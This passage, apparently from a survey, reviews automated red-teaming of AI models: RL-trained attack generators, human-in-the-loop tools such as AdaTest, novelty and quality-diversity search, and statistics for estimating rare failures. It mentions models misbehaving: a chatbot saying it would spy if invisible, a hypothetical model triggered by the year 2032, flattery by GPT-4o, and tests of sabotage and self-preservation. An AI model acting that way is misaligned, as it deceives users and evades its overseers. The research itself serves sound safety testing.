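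Tests with planted faults can hide this weakness. Li and colleagues built their 130 faulty models by combining an object detector with a second network that lowers the score unless the picture has a chosen attribute, such as a beach in the background. Every fault therefore had a short name. The agent's good results don't show how it would do on faults that lack a short name.

### Whether a person should steer

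A person who steers the search can decide which failures matter. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the people testing the captioning model looked for mistakes that would seriously mislead a visually impaired person in a kitchen or a school. A person may also think of a test that the program missed. For Persian cats, the search by Wiles and colleagues settled on a green background. Someone who knows where snow leopards live might first have tried cats walking in snow, which were five times as likely to be labeled "snow leopard".

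Having a person steer the search takes time, though. At 20 minutes per category, one AdaVision session for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would take about 333 hours. Tong and colleagues argue that human ingenuity shouldn't limit testing. SNAFUE ran thousands of attacks and needed a person only to interpret the results.

None of these studies compared the failures found by a person and an agent given the same target, pictures and time. The closest compared MAIA with human experts who used its tools, but it measured their descriptions of units inside a network. It suggests that an agent can take over much of the work of proposing and testing explanations. Deciding which failures matter is harder to delegate, so ModelAuditor asks the user about the intended setting before it starts. A person who joins only at the end should see the failure rates and a random sample of the pictures as well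 as the written description, which wouldn't by itself reveal a missing saltshaker or an understated risk of missing melanomas.

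## Language models write tests for language models, 2022–2024

A chatbot's input is text, so people can read every input a search tries, and there is no image model that could draw the wrong thing. In 2022 the main limit was the number of tests, because people wrote most of them by hand. A program that replaced them had to write tests that were both effective and different from one another.

### What 324 people could cover

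*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke its chatbots into harmful replies. Each worker wrote a plan, talked to a chatbot for up to about four turns, and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. At every turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to find a harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them as successful.

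That was enough data to compare four kinds of chatbot. Those trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the replies people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew larger. The other three kinds showed no such trend.

The collection also had large gaps. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, so it mostly reflects what those 50 thought of trying. Some workers kept reusing the same template because they earned more by finishing more tasks. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned Python. Anthropic's staff found a class of role-play attacks that the crowdworkers' data doesn't contain. Workers who asked about weapons or illegal drugs may not have known enough chemistry to tell whether the answers were dangerous or nonsense.

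People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 conversations. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

### One model asks, another answers, a third marks

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had a language model write the tests. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, using written instructions to be respectful and polite. The generator was Gopher too, with a different prompt. The search has three steps:

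1. The generator writes a question.
2. The target answers it.
3. The judge reads both and estimates the probability $r$ that the answer is offensive. An estimate of 0.5 or more counts as a failure.

The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke other chatbots. Its labels matched human labels about 85% of the time, so some of the failures it flagged were presumably false alarms. The search needs only black-box access to the target model and can use any judge that can score a reply.

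Perez and colleagues compared four ways of producing the questions. The simplest is zero-shot generation, in which the prompt contains no examples. They gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and let it continue. Repeating this with random sampling produced half a million distinct questions. The target gave offensive answers to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 in total.

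Few-shot generation puts examples into the prompt. The program picks five of the earlier questions, adds them to the list and lets Gopher write the next item. It favours questions that worked, choosing each one with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\,r/T}, \qquad T=0.1$$

A question whose answer scored 0.9 is therefore $e^{9}/e^{1}\approx 3{,}000$ times as likely to become an example as one whose answer scored 0.1. A smaller $T$ would favour the successful questions even more.

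Supervised learning changes the generator's weights instead of its prompt. Perez and colleagues fine-tuned Gopher on 90% of the zero-shot questions that had caused failures. They went through this data only once so that the generator wouldn't memorise it.

Reinforcement learning starts from that fine-tuned generator and lets it practise. It writes a question, the target answers, and the generator receives a reward of

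$$R=-\ln(1-r)$$

which is 0.69 when the judge is undecided ($r=0.5$) and 4.6 when it is 99% sure that the answer is offensive. Training then makes questions with high rewards more likely. Left alone, this tends to end with the generator repeating one successful question, so the researchers added a penalty for drifting away from the generator's starting point:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

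The first term falls as the expected reward rises. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the generator's next-word probabilities have moved from their starting values. Perez and colleagues tried three values of the weight $\alpha$, which sets the balance between the two terms.

The table compares the results with questions that people wrote for an earlier study. Overlap measures, from 0 to 100, how closely a question's wording matches the most similar of 1,000 others, so a high score means little diversity.

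| How the questions were made | Offensive answers | Overlap in wording | Questions that were themselves offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 2.3% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 7.1% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 9.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.4$ | 13.9% | 51.8 | 13.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.35$ | 27.7% | 79.3 | 19.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.3$ | 42.3% | 84.4 | 18.9% |
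| Written by people | 11.7% | 48.5 | 35.6% |

With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning roughly matched the human attackers on both success and variety while producing far fewer rude questions. That matters to an overseer because an insulting reply is more surprising when the question was polite.

A small generator also did surprisingly well. With few-shot prompts and a very low $T$, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher drew offensive answers 13.4% of the time, with an overlap of only 33.7. At that setting, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, about the same share as for the human attackers.

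### Four questions in five about being invisible

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The generator had converged on one subject that reliably brought out bad behaviour.

As with SNAFUE's synthetic patches, nothing in the training rewarded variety. Only the KL penalty limited how far the generator could drift from the original model. When the researchers lowered the penalty's weight from 0.4 to 0.3, the failure rate tripled, but the share of three-word sequences that were unique fell from 60.5% to 23.3%. Researchers have since tried to fix this by rewarding novelty.

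The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how much an overseer learns. At a failure rate of 42.3%, a thousand questions produce 423 failures, most of them probably about invisibility. A thousand zero-shot questions produce only 37, but these could reveal a dozen different problems. The overlap score is also imperfect because it compares wording, and two questions with no words in common can trigger the same fault.

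### From 18,444 failures to a few patterns

Perez and colleagues had 18,444 bad answers, too many to read individually, so they summarised them in two ways. First, they represented each failing zero-shot question as the average of its word embeddings and grouped the questions into 100 clusters. One cluster held questions about what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, and another held questions about embarrassing or memorable moments. From examples like these, the researchers concluded that the chatbot accepted dubious premises too readily. They suggested adding examples of a speaker rejecting such premises to its prompt or training data.

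Second, they looked for phrases that often appeared in answers judged offensive. The judge flagged 82.2% of answers containing "an idiot" and 47.6% of those containing "this joke". One of the jokes, about dyslexia, occurs 546 times in Gopher's training data, so a developer could find and delete it. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive answers, 37 never appeared in the conversations that people had written for the earlier study.

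In one harmless example, the generator continued its list with a question asking which superpower the chatbot would pick, and why. The chatbot picked invisibility, saying it is always useful to be able to spy on people. Across all the zero-shot questions, the judge flagged 46.3% of the answers that mentioned "invisibility", compared with 3.7% of answers in general. The cluster about life without consequences also included a question about becoming invisible. From these results, a person could describe a pattern in which the chatbot says it would misbehave if nobody could catch it.

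Does that description predict new failures? Perez and colleagues don't report a test against matched questions about, say, flying. Their reinforcement learning run gives a partial answer, though. Suppose that every one of the 22% of questions without the word "invisible" had failed. The questions with the word would still have had to fail at a rate of at least

$$\frac{0.423-0.22}{0.78}\approx 0.26$$

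to reach the overall figure. That is about seven times the zero-shot rate, and the true figure is probably higher. The generator had tuned the rest of each question as well, so the word may not deserve all the credit.

The clusters have no such support because the researchers built them from failures alone. The clusters can therefore suggest false descriptions, as the groups of errors in Johnson and colleagues' study did.

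### Changing the subject

Perez and colleagues could look for a different kind of failure by rewriting one line of the prompt, which usually took a few minutes. When they asked for questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 answers contained a phone number. They detected the numbers with a simple text pattern, which left little room for argument about what counted. Of the 2,790 distinct numbers, 479 were in the training data, including about 200 helplines. The chatbot sometimes gave out a hospital's number as its own. The same search for home addresses found only one, which was apparently made up.

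Another test compared how the chatbot talked about different groups of people. The generator wrote the names of the groups and a set of questions with a blank for the name, and the researchers put every group into every question. This is close to a controlled comparison, since only the group changes. The chatbot was offensive more often about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims, which the researchers attribute to its written instructions. The generator was less reliable at naming groups, and its list included gnomes and people who like brunch.

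The researchers also let the generator hold whole conversations with the chatbot. With hostile prompts, the chatbot gave offensive answers more often as a conversation went on, and each offensive answer made the next more likely. The researchers would not have found this by testing only single questions.

Using Gopher as both generator and target may have helped to expose memorised data. Perez and colleagues expect a model to ask about things it has memorised, and in one case the generator asked for a particular organisation's email address, which the target supplied. Using the same model also limits coverage, because Gopher will rarely ask about subjects it rarely writes about. The researchers tried to compensate by generating hundreds of thousands of questions, and advised overseers to examine small groups of failures as carefully as large ones.

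### Taking turns with the model

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that keeps a person in the search for failures. It starts with a topic and a few example tests, each pairing an input with a statement of what the target model should or shouldn't do. The program puts about seven of these tests into a prompt for GPT-3, usually with the strongest failures last, where they have the most influence. GPT-3 writes dozens of new tests, and the program runs them on the target and ranks them by how badly the target did. The person reviews the top few, discards any that are unfair, and files the rest under topics and subtopics. The accepted tests then go into the next prompt.

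One user tested a commercial classifier that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. It correctly gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. Its confidence in "positive" rose to 0.28 for a suggested sentence about pizza not being "any good", to 0.60 for one about Thai escargot, and to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The user went from a pass to a clear failure in a few steps, all of them readable, without access to the classifier's gradients.

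Ten people with a background in machine learning tested two models in eight-minute sessions. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write tests and templates themselves. Across 80 sessions, someone found fewer failures with AdaTest only once. Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a moderation system labelled toxic, and found about ten times as many with AdaTest. They always worked without AdaTest first, so some of the gain could be practice, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for at most a factor of 2.5.

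The second group's results also depended on who the user was. Half were progressives and half conservatives, and each person wrote statements for both sides. Raters from each side then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for that side. They accepted statements about twice as often when the writer was from their own side. GPT-3 could generate sentences but couldn't identify which ones a conservative would really write.

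AdaTest's users also repaired the target model by fine-tuning it on the failures they found, then searched again. One classifier had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After fine-tuning, it labelled nearly everything on the subject as neutral, including plainly hostile or critical statements, and it took another round of testing to catch this.

AdaTest left users to think of topics and explanations themselves. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six specialists in algorithmic harm use it and built a new version, AdaTest++, based on what they saw. One specialist noticed that a classifier had labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that it goes wrong whenever good news comes before bad news. In AdaTest++, a user can type such a guess as a request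 and get a batch of new sentences that fit it. This lets the user test the guess in seconds, a step that many of the image studies left out.

Six software practitioners then tried AdaTest++ for half an hour each. The language model wrote 80% of the failing tests in one task and 64% in the other. The participants' first ideas came mostly from their own lives, and one tested a question-answering bot on arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was nearby. Later, unexpected results among the model's suggestions gave them new ideas for tests. The study was too small to show whether AdaTest++ beats AdaTest, and nobody checked how many of the participants' explanations were true.

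### Tools for attacking a classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to make failures extremely rare. They trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which a character gets hurt, and counted any injury it let through as a failure. They tried to train a language model to find such failures but didn't succeed, so they hired contractors and gave them better tools.

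The tools used white-box access to the classifier. One used gradients to highlight the words that most influenced the classifier's score. The other let the contractor click on a word and see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor still had to make sure that the story described someone being hurt.

| Average time to find one failure | Without tools | With tools |
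|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Classifier retrained on earlier attacks | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Redwood's tools cut the time by 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the retrained one. That is much less than AdaTest's fivefold gain, but the two studies used different tasks and baselines. Redwood's tools also suggest one word at a time and leave the person to think of the attack, whereas AdaTest proposes complete sentences.

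Contractors needed about twice as long to make the retrained classifier fail as they did the original, a difference that an ordinary test set could not detect. On a random sample of story continuations, each classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries.

But a longer search time doesn't mean that the worst failures are gone. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases. In a small sample of the failures they found against the retrained classifier, one of the most serious only implied that a character's father was already dead. Ziegler and colleagues used the same tools and found failures with direct injuries, so an overseer who relied on the contractors' results would have overestimated the classifier. The tools also produced individual failures, and a person who wanted to predict the next one had to work out what they had in common.

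### Writing the whole test set

Language models soon wrote fixed test sets as well. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a second 2022 paper, Perez and other colleagues used them to write questions about a model's behaviour. One resulting collection, on advanced AI risk, has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions. A fixed set makes it easy to compare models, and a program can mark the answers without judging free text. But the set doesn't adapt to the target as AdaTest does, and a badly written question gives a misleading result for every model that answers it.

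*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* examined that collection and found various problems that could make results from it unreliable. It also estimated that 45% of the safety benchmarks in one public database contained questions written by models, and warned that developers who don't check such questions may become overconfident and release unsafe systems.

By 2025, tools that generate whole scenarios were replacing hand-run searches and fixed lists of questions. Anthropic used one such tool, Bloom, to produce tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, for 16 leading models in a few days.

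## How the generator limits what can be found, 2021 onward

A language model can write thousands of tests in an afternoon, but they can reveal only failures triggered by inputs it has some chance of writing. In 2021, the search by Casper and colleagues was similarly limited to features that the image generator BigGAN could generate. The limit is harder to notice with text generators, because a long list of fluent questions doesn't reveal which questions are missing.

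### The chance of missing a failure

Let $q$ be the probability that a single try proposes a particular kind of failure. One try misses it with probability $1-q$. If the tries are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the chance of finding it at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Chance per try | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 1 million tries | 3 million tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
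| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the generator produces a given failure with probability $q$ on each try, a 95% chance of finding it takes roughly $3/q$ tries, or 3 million for a failure produced once in a million tries. If the judge detects only half of these failures, the effective $q$ halves and the search needs 6 million tries.

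If $q$ is zero, no amount of search helps. SNAFUE, for example, can never paste in a baseball if no photograph in its collection shows one. A language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability, but a probability of one in $10^{20}$ is effectively zero. The format of a search can also rule failures out. A program that asks single questions can't find a failure that appears only in the fifth turn of a conversation, and a program that tests one chatbot can't find failures that arise when several AI agents interact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that failures between agents often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory.

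The formula also assumes that $q$ stays constant. A search that learns from its successes raises $q$ for failures like those it has already found and usually lowers it for the rest.

### What a clean result is worth

Nobody knows $q$ for a failure that hasn't been seen yet. When a search finds nothing, the target may have no serious faults, or the generator may have had almost no chance of proposing a test that would reveal them.

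Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises on well-known models, along with 104 research papers. Each exercise covered only a limited set of vulnerabilities. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, so the harder subjects may have gone untested. Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming can't guarantee safety, and that offering it as an answer to every concern about a model "verges on security theater". But all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The researchers recommend that testers list the important risks they knowingly left out, which would at least show an overseer where $q$ was zero.

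Red-teaming that finds no harmful responses still puts a limit on how common they are likely to be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts has only a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful responses to the full set. At a rate of 0.1% the chance is 59%, and at 0.01% it is 95%. A developer who sees no harmful responses can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That limit is useful for common failures but nearly useless for rare, catastrophic ones.

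Even this bound is too generous if many of the prompts are variations on one another. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 independent ones.

The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found that the adversarial prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The comparison covers ordinary use, so the adversarial prompts may still resemble what attackers write. But without reason to think that the test prompts resemble those in use, zero failures in a test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

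The same reasoning applies to a search that adapts to its target, except that the whole search counts as a single trial, however many prompts it tries. Suppose a search finds a certain fault in 90% of models that have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of models that don't. A clean result is then nine times as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one (0.9 against 0.1), which is strong evidence from one search. If the false-alarm rate were 85% and the detection rate stayed the same, the ratio would be only 1.5 (0.15 against 0.1). To measure the detection rate, a developer has to run the search on a model known to have the fault. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the rate.

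### From the generator's rate to the rate in use

Finding failures doesn't show how often users will encounter them. For example, Perez and colleagues reached a 42.3% failure rate mainly with questions about being invisible, which real users seldom ask.

If both frequencies are known, a method called importance sampling can correct the rate by giving each input a weight:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{real}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F(x_i) \qquad\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{real}}(x)}{P_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

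$F(x_i)$ is 1 if the target failed on input $x_i$ and 0 if it didn't. $P_{\text{real}}$ is the probability that a real user produces the input, and $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability that the generator does.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, 100 of them about being invisible, and the target fails only on 40 of those. The raw failure rate is 4%. If one real message in 100,000 is about being invisible, each question about invisibility has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, and the corrected failure rate is 40 × 0.0001/1,000, or four in a million.

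Now suppose that one real message in 1,000 asks for help with a tax form, that the target gets a tenth of these wrong, and that the generator never writes about tax. These errors occur 100 times in every million messages, but the estimate misses them because the generated inputs include no tax questions to reweight. The true rate is 104 in a million, 26 times the corrected figure. Reweighting can correct for inputs that the generator proposes too often or too seldom, but not for those it never proposes.

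Importance sampling also requires knowing the probability of each input in real use. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used it on small language models to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to see by random sampling. They could calculate the weights because they had specified the input distribution exactly, but no formula gives the distribution of what people type into a chatbot.

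The real frequencies can also change. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A generator whose prompts never mention the date would miss this failure, and so would a perfect sample of today's users. In 2032 the failure could go from never happening to happening in every conversation. Hilton argued that methods that examine a model's internals have a better chance of catching such cases than black-box tests do.

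### Why rewarding success narrows the search

A generator trained only to cause failures gets no extra reward for finding a second kind of failure once it can reliably cause one. It maximizes its average reward by repeating its most successful question.

The penalty that Perez and colleagues used, which keeps the generator close to its starting point, softens this effect without removing it. In the ideal case, where training finds the exact optimum, the trained generator asks question $x$ with a probability proportional to

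$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\lambda}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the question's probability before training, $R(x)$ is its reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Take two questions that were equally likely at the start. The judge is 99% sure that the first gets an offensive answer, for a reward of 4.6, and 90% sure about the second, for a reward of 2.3. With $\alpha=0.4$, the trained generator asks the first question about 32 times as often as the second. With $\alpha=0.3$, the ratio is about 215. Yet both questions expose failures, and an overseer who already knows about the first would learn more from the second.

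SNAFUE's image patches were redundant for much the same reason.

### Rewarding novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the generator for asking something new. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) borrowed this idea from research on exploration, where programs earn a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In outline, the generator's reward becomes

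$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{failure}}-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}+\mu_1 N_{\text{words}}+\mu_2 N_{\text{meaning}}$$

The first two terms are the old reward and penalty. $N_{\text{words}}$ falls when a question repeats sequences of words from earlier questions, and $N_{\text{meaning}}$ falls when its embedding is close to theirs.

If the weight on meaning is 5 and the other terms are ignored, another question about invisibility scores 4.6 for the failure, but its average similarity to earlier questions is 0.9, so the penalty is 4.5 and the total is 0.1. A weaker question on a fresh subject scores 2.3, but its similarity is 0.2, so the penalty is 1.0 and the total is 1.3. Training now favours the fresh subject until it too becomes familiar.

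Hong and colleagues report that this widened the range of test questions while keeping them at least as effective as those from existing methods. However, *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on a question's similarity to past ones become less effective at encouraging variety as training continues.

### Keeping the best case of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) takes a different approach, in which questions compete only with others of the same kind. It uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the best solution found so far in each cell of a grid. In the question-answering example, the aim is to find trivia questions that a small language model gets wrong. The grid has three dimensions: the question's topic, its length, and the word it asks with, such as "who" or "when". The search goes as follows:

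1. Pick a question already in the grid, and pick a cell for the new question, such as long history questions with "when".
2. Have a language model rewrite the question to fit that cell.
3. Put the new question to the target, and have a judge compare its answer with one from a larger model.
4. If the new question exposes an error more clearly than the one in the cell, replace the old one. If the cell is empty, fill it.
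5. Repeat with another question and another cell.

A very effective history question can fill only its own cell, so the search still has to find questions about geography and sport. The history question can still be a starting point for questions in neighbouring cells. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that covers the method, explains that a prompt that works in one category often works in another after small changes.

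The grid is also easy for an overseer to read, since each failure has a label. But the label describes what the generator was meant to write, and someone still has to check that it explains the error. A model that fails on a long history question may have trouble with dates and do just as badly on short questions.

People have to choose the categories before the search starts, and the categories stay fixed. If nobody lists tax as a topic, the grid will have no cell for it. The number of cells also limits how many prompts a run can store, although a single run can yield hundreds.

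### Choosing goals separately from pursuing them

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel et al., 2024), from OpenAI, split automated red-teaming into two stages. The first produced a large, varied set of goals, each with its own criteria for success. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to pursue whichever goal it received. One goal was to make the target urge the user to exercise every day, and the attacker earned the reward only if the target's reply did that.

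This removes much of the incentive to settle on one subject. An attacker given the exercise goal earns no reward for provoking an insult, even if it can do so reliably. Variety now depends mainly on the list of goals, which a person can read and extend before training starts. But an attacker could still use the same trick for every goal, so the second stage also rewards it for approaches that differ from its earlier attempts.

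In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained several specialised attackers to fill a grid that pairs 14 categories of risk, such as privacy and elections, with styles of attack. They told each attacker which cell to aim for and rewarded it for producing a prompt that belonged there. Their method covered about 28% more of the grid than earlier methods.

### New failures or new wording?

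A novelty reward compares questions, so it can't show whether two of them expose different failures or the same one. The overlap score of Perez and colleagues has the same limitation. "Nobody ever counts the till, so how much would you take?" shares hardly a word with the questions about invisibility but may expose the same fault. Wang and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work, arguing that differences in wording or embeddings don't always mean differences in risk or style.

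Counting cells is better, but it can still overstate how many separate faults a target has. If the target drops its caution whenever someone asks it to play a character, an attacker could use that one fault to fill the role-play cell in each of the 14 risk categories.

Some of the best evidence for new kinds of failure comes from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Their search had to meet minimum requirements for variety and for the number of threat categories in which it found vulnerabilities. It found 47 vulnerabilities in an open model, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. They classed 12 of the 47 as new patterns of attack. Without the variety requirement, the search used only a few templates, and without the category requirement, it missed whole categories.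 They report full coverage, but this means only that the search found at least one failure in each of six categories they chose themselves.

These methods produce new wording and new combinations of known categories, but there is little evidence that they find kinds of failure nobody had thought of. Sorting the failures by cause would help settle the question. A developer could fine-tune the target model on the failures from one cell, then check whether attacks from other cells still work. If attacks from another cell also stop working, the two cells probably share a fault.

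### When the target is more capable than the generator

Varied attack strategies don't help much if the generator can't carry them out. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairings of AI attackers and targets and found that attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

This is awkward for overseers, who may prefer to test a new model with an older one they already trust. If the older model finds few faults, the new one may be safer or may be too capable for that attacker, and the test result doesn't show which. An overseer could get some idea of which is true by running the same attacker on an equally capable model with known faults, and should in any case report how capable the attacker was. Panfilov and colleagues expect human testers to become less effective too, because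 models keep improving while people's abilities stay much the same.

However, their experiments measured something narrower than the search for interpretable failures. Each attacker received a harmful request that the target was supposed to refuse, and had to persuade or trick the target into complying, so the kind of failure was known from the start. Many failures that matter to an overseer occur without persuasion or trickery. In 2025, GPT-4o flattered people who were just asking ordinary questions, and a much weaker model could have written those questions. In Perez and colleagues' experiments, a small version of Gopher also did well against a target 40 times its size.

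A strong attacker can also succeed without revealing much that helps predict the next failure. For example, it might use a long argument that is tailored to one request. Capability matters more to an overseer when the failure appears only on difficult work. A generator that can't write a realistic research task can't reveal how the target cheats on one, and a weak judge might miss the cheating.

### Better generators, real users and several tools

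Developers can train generators to handle a wider range of goals. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, point out that a generator trained with an ordinary content-safety judge may learn to provoke only profanity. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, many kinds of written goals, and had a larger model write examples and a marking scheme for each. After reinforcement learning, the small model was also better at pursuing goals it had never seen in training, according to detectors that weren't used in the training. An overseer can therefore test for a new worry by describing it, without first building a judge, though someone still has to think of the worry. Developers can also use the target as its own generator, since it may have information about itself that other models lack.

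Records of real use can supply inputs that neither a person nor a model would have thought of, like the tax questions above. These inputs also appear at roughly their real-world frequencies, so there is less need to weight them. But records of past use can't show what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked, and attackers change their methods in response to each model. Rare failures also remain a problem. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that OpenAI's simulations of real use, which estimate how often a model misbehaves, become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

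Using several tools with different biases can help more than running one tool for longer. Suppose one generator proposes failure A once in 1,000 tries and failure B once in 10 million, and a second generator does the opposite. With 10,000 tries, the first generator alone will almost certainly find A but has only a 0.1% chance of finding B. Splitting the tries equally between them gives a 99.3% chance of finding each. The tests with planted faults in image classifiers offer some support for this, because different methods revealed different faults. But the benefit shrinks if the generators are alike. Two models that learned from the same text may both have a tiny $q$ for the same failures.

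### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Another reply is to estimate how likely a failure is before anyone has seen it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a chatbot can answer the same query in different ways, so a query that usually gets a safe answer might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, and they measure it either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful one.

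The most dangerous queries follow a pattern. Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, it approximately satisfies

$$-\ln p_n = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fit it to the ten most dangerous queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then $-\ln p_n$ has fallen from 9.2 to 4.6, so each tenfold increase in $n$ halves it. It falls to 2.3 at 10,000 queries and 1.15 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.1 and about 0.32. A developer who tested 1,000 queries probably saw no harmful answer, but should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce one about a third of the time.

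In tests with requests for dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The forecasts also depend heavily on which queries were in the test, because each comes from a line fitted to ten points.

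They also used the forecasts to choose between generators. With a fixed budget, a developer could run many queries on a cheap model or fewer on a better one. Choosing by forecast gave the right option in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast choice was right 79% of the time.

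These forecasts extend a test's results to more queries of the same sort. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the queries in deployment differ from those in the test. The developer must also define the behaviour in advance, because nobody can measure the probability of an undefined failure.

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. Their program, RARETRAP, turns random numbers into prompts, keeps the prompts with the worst results, and tries similar numbers to find worse ones. If it keeps the worst tenth three times, and 30 of the next 100 prompts then cross the danger threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. Random sampling would need about 100,000 prompts to produce 30 such cases. Because the program records the fraction kept at each stage, it can calculate a probability, which ordinary red-teaming does not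 provide. However, the probability applies only to the program's artificial prompts, which it builds from the embeddings of a separate language model, and the estimate can change considerably if a different embedding model is used. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of failure rates in real use.

Rare failures can also come from rare answers to an ordinary prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has the target write many partial answers and spends more of the budget on continuing those that seem to be leading to the failure. Each continued answer carries a weight that keeps the final probability correct.

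An example may be more useful to an overseer than a probability, because the overseer can read it, diagnose it and use it in training. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, extended the scenario-writing tool Bloom to find such examples. Their version revises its approach after each conversation and steers the target's choice of words towards the behaviour being tested. It keeps only answers that the unsteered target would have been about as likely to give as those Bloom normally finds. The steered version brought out more of the behaviour in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. In six combinations they examined more closely, ordinary sampling needed 11 to 898 answers to match one steered answer.

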